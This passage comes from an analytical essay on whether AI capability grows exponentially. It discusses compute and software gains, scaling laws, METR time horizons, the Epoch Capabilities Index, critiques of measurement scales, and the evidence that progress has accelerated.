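Now suppose instead that the whole threefold software gain depends on compute. Software progress is then compute growth raised to the power of 0.68 (because 5^0.68 ≈ 3), and the same slowdown would give

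1.49 × 1.49^0.68 ≈ 2 times a year

Economists calculate total factor productivity as the part of economic growth that they can't explain by adding up workers and machines. This remainder includes new technology, but also anything they have left out or measured badly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate software progress in the same way, as the rise in capability that training compute doesn't explain. It argues that this method fails when gains depend on scale. In its extreme example, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stagnate, however good the algorithms became.

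One thing the remainder leaves out is people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI research like the output of an industry:

output = A × computing power^0.2 × researchers^0.8

A is the unexplained productivity. The exponents come from the share of research organisations' output that goes to pay, and were not fitted to the data. With an exponent of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years doubles research output only every ten years, which matches the long-run growth of AI papers and patents. Benchmark results improved faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years, possibly because AI's share of all computing power was growing.

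Researchers aren't among the inputs in the convergence argument, but software progress depends on them and on the compute they use for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the number of people at AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT. That growth can't continue for long, so software progress would have to slow unless each researcher achieved more, perhaps with help from AI.

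### The case for multiplying anyway

A supporter of the convergence argument can accept much of this and reply that it matters little while compute keeps growing. If some software gains appear only in larger training runs, developers will keep getting them as long as they keep scaling up. Such gains also strengthen the case for compute, because more of it lets researchers get more out of ideas they already have.

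Forethought suggests that larger runs may also make new ideas easier to find. A method whose advantage grows with scale may be hard to distinguish from noise in a small experiment but obvious in a large one. If researchers had not yet discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* offers another defence, which is that large training runs tend to break down and many changes to network designs were valuable mainly because they prevented this. An experiment with small models shows almost no benefit from these changes, although developers could not have used today's compute without them. On this view, compute and software each make the other useful, which supports the claim that they work together but not that they are separate.

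The evidence mostly suggests that compute matters more than software at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance in the best language models to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the paper's data. Better software had its largest effects below the frontier, where it made existing abilities cheaper.

Yet some software progress doesn't need more compute. The 15-fold gain from newer recipes and data came at a fixed compute budget. Ho notes in his review that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason. We don't know how much of this progress would continue if growth in frontier compute slowed. The experiment that measured the 15-fold gain only went up to 10^19 FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute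 to train.

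## What it means for capability to grow exponentially

Ten times as much effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable. Researchers have measured how ability responds to compute most precisely for one narrow skill, predicting the next token in a text.

### Error falls slowly as compute grows

For each token, a model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call the average over many tokens the loss. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. A scaling law relates the loss L to the training compute C:

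L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the unavoidable error, and the second term is the reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly more compute shrinks it. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, α is about 0.05, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Five times more compute, about a year's growth at the current pace, multiplies the reducible error by

5^(−0.05) ≈ 0.92

and so cuts it by about 8%. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, which is 8.6 years of growth.

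The 2020 law had no floor term, E, so it treated all of the error as reducible. The Chinchilla formula includes one, and its reducible error falls faster. If both of its exponents are about 0.35, and weights and tokens each grow with the square root of compute, then α is about 0.175 and fivefold compute removes 25% of the reducible error. That 25% applies only to the loss above the floor, so if the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, the total falls by less than 4%.

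Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, is impressed that these laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that the models built on them are far better than earlier ones. Yet he calls the laws "proof of poor but predictable scaling", because steady gains require exponentially growing resources. Computer scientists usually take that as a sign that a method is close to brute force. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times more compute. He said that halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and that the halving after that would probably be "game over".

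Benchmark scores can follow a similar pattern. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, it charted the model's accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics contest against compute, using a logarithmic scale for compute. The points lay close to a straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by about the same factor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts this as a general rule, writing in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

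These two laws give different curves for ability when compute grows exponentially. If ability is the logarithm of compute, it rises in a straight line, as Kurzweil told Kelly. If ability is one divided by the loss, which is how Ord defines accuracy, the 2020 law makes it grow exponentially, but only by about 8% a year. People who call AI progress exponential don't usually mean either of these.

Ord also argued that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor but don't change the exponent. That may be too pessimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. At least one better algorithm therefore seems to have improved the exponent too.

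His own explanation of the paradox is that costs had a lot of room to grow, and that the practical value of AI may rise much faster than its technical scores. Altman goes further and calls the value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*. OpenAI has supported this view with two charts showing that its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) hosted a debate about those charts. Ord accepts the numbers but doubts that the compute caused the revenue. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

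### Small gains in accuracy can make tasks much longer

The loss can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Under the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet people who used these models noticed a big improvement each time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer one explanation. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

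H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last (9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09), but makes the longest task a model can complete about ten times longer. Progress would appear to slow to a stop on a benchmark of short questions.

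This is a good reply to anyone who infers stagnation from flattening scores, but it doesn't explain how an 8% drop in loss could produce rapid growth in task length. In the formula, task length is inversely proportional to −ln(p), which is the loss on a single step. Halving that loss doubles the task length, so cutting it by 8% makes tasks only about 8% longer. For task length to double every seven months, errors per step must halve every seven months, and the loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. Errors on the steps that matter could fall much faster than the average error, since most tokens in a text have nothing to do with solving a problem. Reinforcement learning may also reduce them in ways that a scaling law for text doesn't capture. But in either case, the scaling law and compounding alone would not explain rapid exponential growth.

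Sinha and colleagues also tested how far models could get on a long but simple task that required no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the first group, a model with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, with no clear sign of diminishing returns, though the researchers tested at most four sizes from any model family.

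The experiment also contradicted the formula's assumption that accuracy per step stays constant. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell faster when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. Models that had seen their own errors made more of them. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but reasoning models were largely unaffected. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet.

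On realistic tasks, the assumption may fail in the opposite direction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. In a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord now finds fairly convincing, the chance of failure falls as the task goes on. The two models barely differ at a 50% success rate, but Hamilton's estimates of the length of tasks that agents can do 99% of the time differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

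### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures task length in human working time instead of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and METR estimated times for the tasks nobody had timed. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

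For each agent, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper, gives the formula:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's time horizon. The number β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. An agent therefore has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take humans exactly h.

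An agent with a horizon of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks. If its β is 0.7, using base-2 logarithms so that each doubling of task length counts as one unit, it completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

This agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, and METR found that real agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The choice of humans matters even more. When METR tested agents on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, so whether a problem counts as a "one-hour task" depends on who does it. Errors like these affect the growth rate less, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. In the 2025 data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled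 at almost the same pace.

The measure also needs enough tasks that are hard for the best agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR used at the time.

### How Epoch AI builds its capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a very similar formula but has no clock. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

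score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, or its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law.) If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores, so it doesn't have to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard. The index can compare two models with no benchmark in common because other models, scored on several of the same benchmarks, link them. It uses no information about release dates or compute.

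Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can still have very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A ten-point rise in the ECI therefore looks like a modest gain on one benchmark and a large one on the other, which is a good reason not to judge the pace of AI progress from any single benchmark.

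The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while the original scale put GPT-5 at 2.65. But according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, differences between scores are meaningful, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

### One history, three curves

Ho and colleagues, who built the original scale, found that it predicts METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85). Their conversion, with the horizon in minutes, is

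time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability is in the exponent of the time horizon formula, so adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the time horizon, or a doubling about every four months.

The table shows an imaginary series of models that improves by this much each year and reaches GPT-5's score in the fourth row. The last column applies METR's formula with the β of 0.7 from the earlier example.

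| Year | Capability score | Time horizon | Chance of completing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25 seconds | 1% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 3 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 24 minutes | 28% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 75% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 23 hours | 96% |

The same models improve in a straight line in the second column, exponentially in the third and along an S-curve in the fourth. Someone who looked only at the fourth column would conclude that progress took off in year 2 and was nearly over by year 4. All three columns are correct, and the formulas convert each into the others.

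### Lewis's case against every scale

In the essay *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure can establish whether AI capability is growing exponentially, because none has meaningful intervals.

His argument uses a standard distinction between kinds of scale. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal amounts. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or seconds, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Saying that progress is faster or slower than last year requires at least an interval scale, and saying that it's exponential requires a ratio scale.

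If Alice gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and Bob gets 4, she has 50% more marks, but that doesn't make her 50% better at mathematics. Mathematical ability isn't on a ratio scale, even though the marks are. A test with harder questions might have given them 3 and 1, so that Alice had three times as many marks as Bob.

Chess ratings are a better measure because equal differences in rating mean equal changes in the odds. A 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 64%, whether the players are beginners or masters. This works for chess because being good at it is nearly the same as winning, but most work has no opponent. If one model beats another at coding problems 99.9% of the time, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it could still be only slightly better at writing software, since it may just make fewer of the mistakes that decide a contest.

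Lewis's closest comparison for the ECI is IQ. Test makers rank people by their answers and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test makers defined it that way. The ECI's intervals similarly depend on its link function, the curve that converts capability into scores. With the logistic function, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 73%. A different curve would give different distances. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores equally well when Ho and colleagues used it in place of the logistic function.

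He considers this a minor problem, since any sensible curve gives much the same overall picture. He worries more that people design benchmarks around current models. Kwa and colleagues give two examples, HellaSwag and *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose creators filtered out questions that the best models could already answer. New benchmarks therefore tend to focus on whatever current models do badly. If progress slowed while each new benchmark separated similar models more sharply, the two effects could cancel out and leave the index rising in a straight line. Epoch AI's method estimates each benchmark's slope, which should correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same logistic shape.

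Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to an apparent acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models. By his rough estimate, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's test similarly switches from very short tasks to longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon both speed up at around this point, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared flaw. But he admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would fit the same data.

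Lewis thinks the argument also applies to time horizons, even though minutes have a true zero, because the minutes measure how long humans need for a task. That time seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder. An adult can recall 7 × 8 in a second, while a child who hasn't learned it may need a minute, but few people would call the adult 60 times better at mathematics. In METR's data, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the share of tasks completed becomes exponential when expressed in human time.

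He also argues that treating capability as proportional to time horizon leads to an absurd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because any quantity that more than doubles gains more in that step than in its whole previous history. The compute used in the largest training runs has more than doubled many times, and nobody doubts that compute is a real quantity. The example does show that people who call AI progress exponential because of time horizons rarely believe what that implies about ordinary product updates.

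*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides more concrete evidence that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps for AI. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results better than METR's on tasks that were not used to fit it.

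They then plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the chart was almost identical to METR's. So METR's logarithmic chart may be a chart of abstract ability, much like the ECI, with the vertical axis labelled in hours.

### Replies to Lewis

A defender of time horizons can answer that human working time is a real unit, however it relates to intelligence. Ord has doubts about scaling, but he praised METR for comparing very different tasks in a "common currency", and thought the clear trend suggested that it was "measuring something real". Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the length of a job is related to its value. On this view, an exponential trend in time horizons measures growth in how much work a model can do on its own, and we can interpret it without a theory of intelligence.

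Lewis partly agrees, accepting "twice as productive" as a reasonable first guess for a model that can do tasks twice as long. But in the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West called it implausibly simple to value a model in proportion to the length of its tasks. A model that can finish an eight-hour project may be worth far more than eight times one that can only do its one-hour parts, because a person no longer has to plan the project and put the parts together. It may also be worth less than eight times as much if customers need it to succeed more than half the time.

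The more practical reply is that forecasters can manage without a true scale of capability. A commenter on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that engineers face this problem all the time. They list the outcomes they care about and the things they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking whether it works. By this standard, a time horizon is useful if it predicts, say, which jobs a company can hand over to AI, even if nobody can define "twice as capable". Another commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis.

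Lewis also allows that imperfect measures can be useful. Football statistics can predict who will win without measuring how good a player "really" is. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, but scientists still used them to develop a theory that gave temperature a proper scale. AI researchers might eventually develop a proper scale for capability in the same way, though Lewis doubts it will happen soon.

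For now, he thinks money is the least bad measure. It has a true zero, and a dollar of revenue is the same unit for every company. It is therefore meaningful to call revenue growth "exponential", though not necessarily safe to forecast from it. One commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

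### Claims that survive a change of scale

Lewis's argument rules out fewer statements about AI progress than it seems to. Statements that depend only on the order of the results stay true whether the axis shows ECI points, hours or the logarithm of hours.

| Claim | Does it depend on the scale? |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another on a given set of tests | No |
| A model first completed half of the eight-hour tasks in a given month | No |
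| A new model did better than a forecast made on the same measure | No, but the size of the gap does |
| The latest advance was bigger than the one before | Yes |
| Progress is gradually speeding up or slowing down | Yes |
| Capability has doubled | Yes |

Dates are especially robust, and they are often what people want to know. A company that wonders when AI will be able to do a job doesn't need to know how much "capability" the job takes.

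Breaks from a trend are nearly as robust. If the earlier trend in time horizons predicted four hours by a certain date and the best model reached eight, the model beat the forecast on any scale that preserves order, including a logarithmic one. A sudden change of slope also remains visible on every smooth scale, but a gradual one can disappear when the scale changes. Researchers still have to check that the models changed and not the tests, which is the concern behind Lewis's doubts about 2024.

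The fourth premise of the convergence argument therefore needs a specific measure. Suleyman's statement that AI "is exponential" can't be true or false until he says what is doubling. The claim that the time horizon on METR's software tasks doubles every seven months is specific enough to be true or false, and it describes something close to the regular doubling that Kelly looked for in 2017 and could not find.

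## Whether measured capability has followed a steady exponential

The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues' March 2025 study. On their 170 tasks, the time horizons of the best models since 2019 lay very close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart (R² = 0.98), as they would if the doubling time were constant. Doubling every seven months for six years gives about ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase.

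This is still the strongest case for a steady exponential, partly because the method doesn't guarantee one. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date. METR uses the dates only to plot the results, so the points could have fallen on a curve or formed no pattern at all.

However, a high R² is weaker evidence of a constant growth rate than it seems. If a horizon doubled every 8 months for four years and then every 4 months for two, a single straight line fitted on a log scale would still have an R² of 0.97, because the error from ignoring the bend is small compared with the total rise. The growth rate could have doubled near the end of METR's chart and a single line would still fit well.

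### Revisions to the doubling time

Within months, there were signs that measured capability was growing faster than a steady exponential. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He described progress as somewhat faster than before, "but not much faster".

METR revised its figures in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, for a total of 228. METR then retested 14 of its 33 models. The table gives doubling times on the old and new sets of tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

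| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely changed, but METR did not retest any model from before 2023 and reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The lower rows show the bend, which also appears on the original tasks, so the new tasks made it sharper but did not create it.

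The choice of tasks can greatly change the measured growth rate. On the original tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5, released 21 months later, had one of 138 minutes. That is a 16-fold increase, which implies a doubling time of 5.2 months. On the new tasks, the same two models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, a 59-fold increase with an implied doubling time of 3.6 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

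The latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three times the roughly 8 hours they would have reached by November 2026 if the horizon had doubled every seven months from the one hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed in February 2025. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

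*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, had already reported the same pace of growth, about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

The new figure applies to tasks that a computer can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also gave models more open-ended work, such as designing new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful. Without several years of such results, nobody can say whether ability at this kind of work has grown exponentially, or at what rate.

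### Epoch AI's test on held-out data

If a curve has enough freedom to bend, it will fit almost any set of points. A better test is whether it can predict points it hasn't seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applies this test to four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, from competition problems to research-level questions;
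- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale and then compared eight curves, which belong to three families.

| Family | Curves tested | What it would mean for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | Linear | The doubling time never changes |
| Straight segments | Separate lines for reasoning and other models; a line with at most one break, placed wherever the data suggest | The doubling time changes at a break and is otherwise constant |
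| Smooth acceleration | Linear with a logarithmic boost, quadratic, power law, exponential, hyperbolic | The doubling time keeps shrinking |

The hyperbolic curve is the most extreme because it reaches infinity on a fixed date. Even the "exponential" curve is faster than ordinary exponential growth. It describes exponential growth in the logarithm of the time horizon, so the time horizon itself would grow double-exponentially.

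The researchers hid all the data after a cut-off date, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted the following six months. They then revealed one more observation and repeated the process. The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI. They also tried several versions of the data, including a day-by-day version of the record, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Their main conclusions held in every version.

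On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The best predictor across all three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

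WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted it best, with no sign of acceleration. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Another is that the index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

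The three measures that sped up are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have worked hardest to improve. They share many of the same models too, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one development than to independent confirmations. WeirdML, the exception, also involves programming, so the speed-up may not extend to all programming tests.

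Holding back data doesn't entirely remove the advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI's researchers knew when the first reasoning models had appeared and that scores had risen quickly since. One of their candidate curves separates the models on that basis. Another finds its own break, which is a fairer test, but they chose all the candidates after seeing how scores had changed.

### Fourteen points a year against six

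Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI alone, using scores as of 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out and another to the 10 record-setting models without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rose 14 points a year, and the other rose 6. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was already nearly 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

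The latest models are close to the faster line or slightly below it. The prediction interval in the table is the range where Epoch AI expects 90% of new record-setting models to fall.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Trend on that date | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2 to 164.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
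| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160.0 to 168.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | 160.5 to 169.0 |

The two July models were each about 2 points below the line, and neither set a record. By 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 12 weeks, and the trend line had risen to almost 3 points above its score. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since two earlier records since September 2024 had lasted longer and the scores remained inside the interval. The data also end before the October and November releases.

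The slower line is less reliable than the faster one because it depends heavily on its first point. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, arrived almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points more. Progress then picked up, and GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. A line through all ten models rises by 6.4 points a year, or by 10.8 if GPT-4 is left out.

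On the second figure, reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as the models before them, rather than more than twice as fast. The initial jump of nearly 5 points hardly changes. Leaving out GPT-4 is also a choice made in hindsight, and GPT-4 really did lead for a long time. But because a single model can change the slope this much, the ECI alone is much better evidence that capability jumped in late 2024 than that its growth rate more than doubled.

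The choice of starting point could also change the estimate. Epoch AI added a GPT-3.5 score from March 2022 for its April analysis, but left out models from before 2023 when it updated the figures. GPT-3.5 was far weaker than GPT-4, so including it would probably make the older trend steeper and the acceleration smaller.

### Uncertain horizons and a robust doubling time

METR's trend also depends on only 11 record-setting models in Time Horizon 1.1, and the horizons of the newest ones are the most uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. Models would take over a year to improve that much at the current pace and about two years at the old one.

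The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. That is twice as many as before, and the increase helped lower the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Small choices in the analysis matter more when so few tasks determine the answer. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Such corrections can change the trend as well as the individual estimates, because they lower the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones.

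Repeated attempts at each task add less information than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts by the same model were independent, the model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual share was 83%. An eighth attempt usually repeats the result of the first seven, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of tasks than to the number of attempts.

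The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. It had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, so the most recent part of the trend depends largely on estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how much these human times matter. METR treats each time as exactly known and leaves out people who tried a task and failed. The reanalysis accounted for both problems and for tasks that nobody completed.

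| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each time | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as one would expect from errors that affect short and long tasks alike. A 10% error would put a doubling time of 3.6 months anywhere between 3.2 and 4 months, which is far too small a change to explain the drop from seven months to 3.6.

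ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. The opposite error is possible where METR relied on estimates, if experts tend to overestimate how long the biggest projects take.

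The reanalysis kept METR's tasks and its assumption about how difficulty rises with human time. The January revision had already shown that new tasks can change the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Nguyen and Fithian's alternative method gives different horizons mainly between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which is when the trend seems to bend. Their method could therefore change the apparent size or date of the bend, although they do not dispute that growth has been exponential overall.

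### A single break or continuous acceleration

A constant seven-month doubling time no longer fits the data, but it is harder to tell whether the doubling time dropped once and then held steady or is still shrinking. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fit past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

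METR's own estimates slightly support a single break. On the January 2026 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 2.9 months (89 days), while the November estimate is 3.6 months. Under continuous acceleration, the later estimate should be shorter. But the two estimates come from different tasks, and METR corrected its statistical model between them, so the comparison can't settle the question.

The measured pace of growth in the ECI depends on the end date. The record rose by 11.4 points from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a pace of 21 points a year, which could have looked like a second acceleration in late April. The record then rose by less than a point over the next four months, and the average pace since October fell to 13.5 points a year, almost exactly the rate since September 2024.

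Stronger evidence of a second break exists for one company, Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential information about the company. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

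dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's published chart and found that the points also fit well if scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out.

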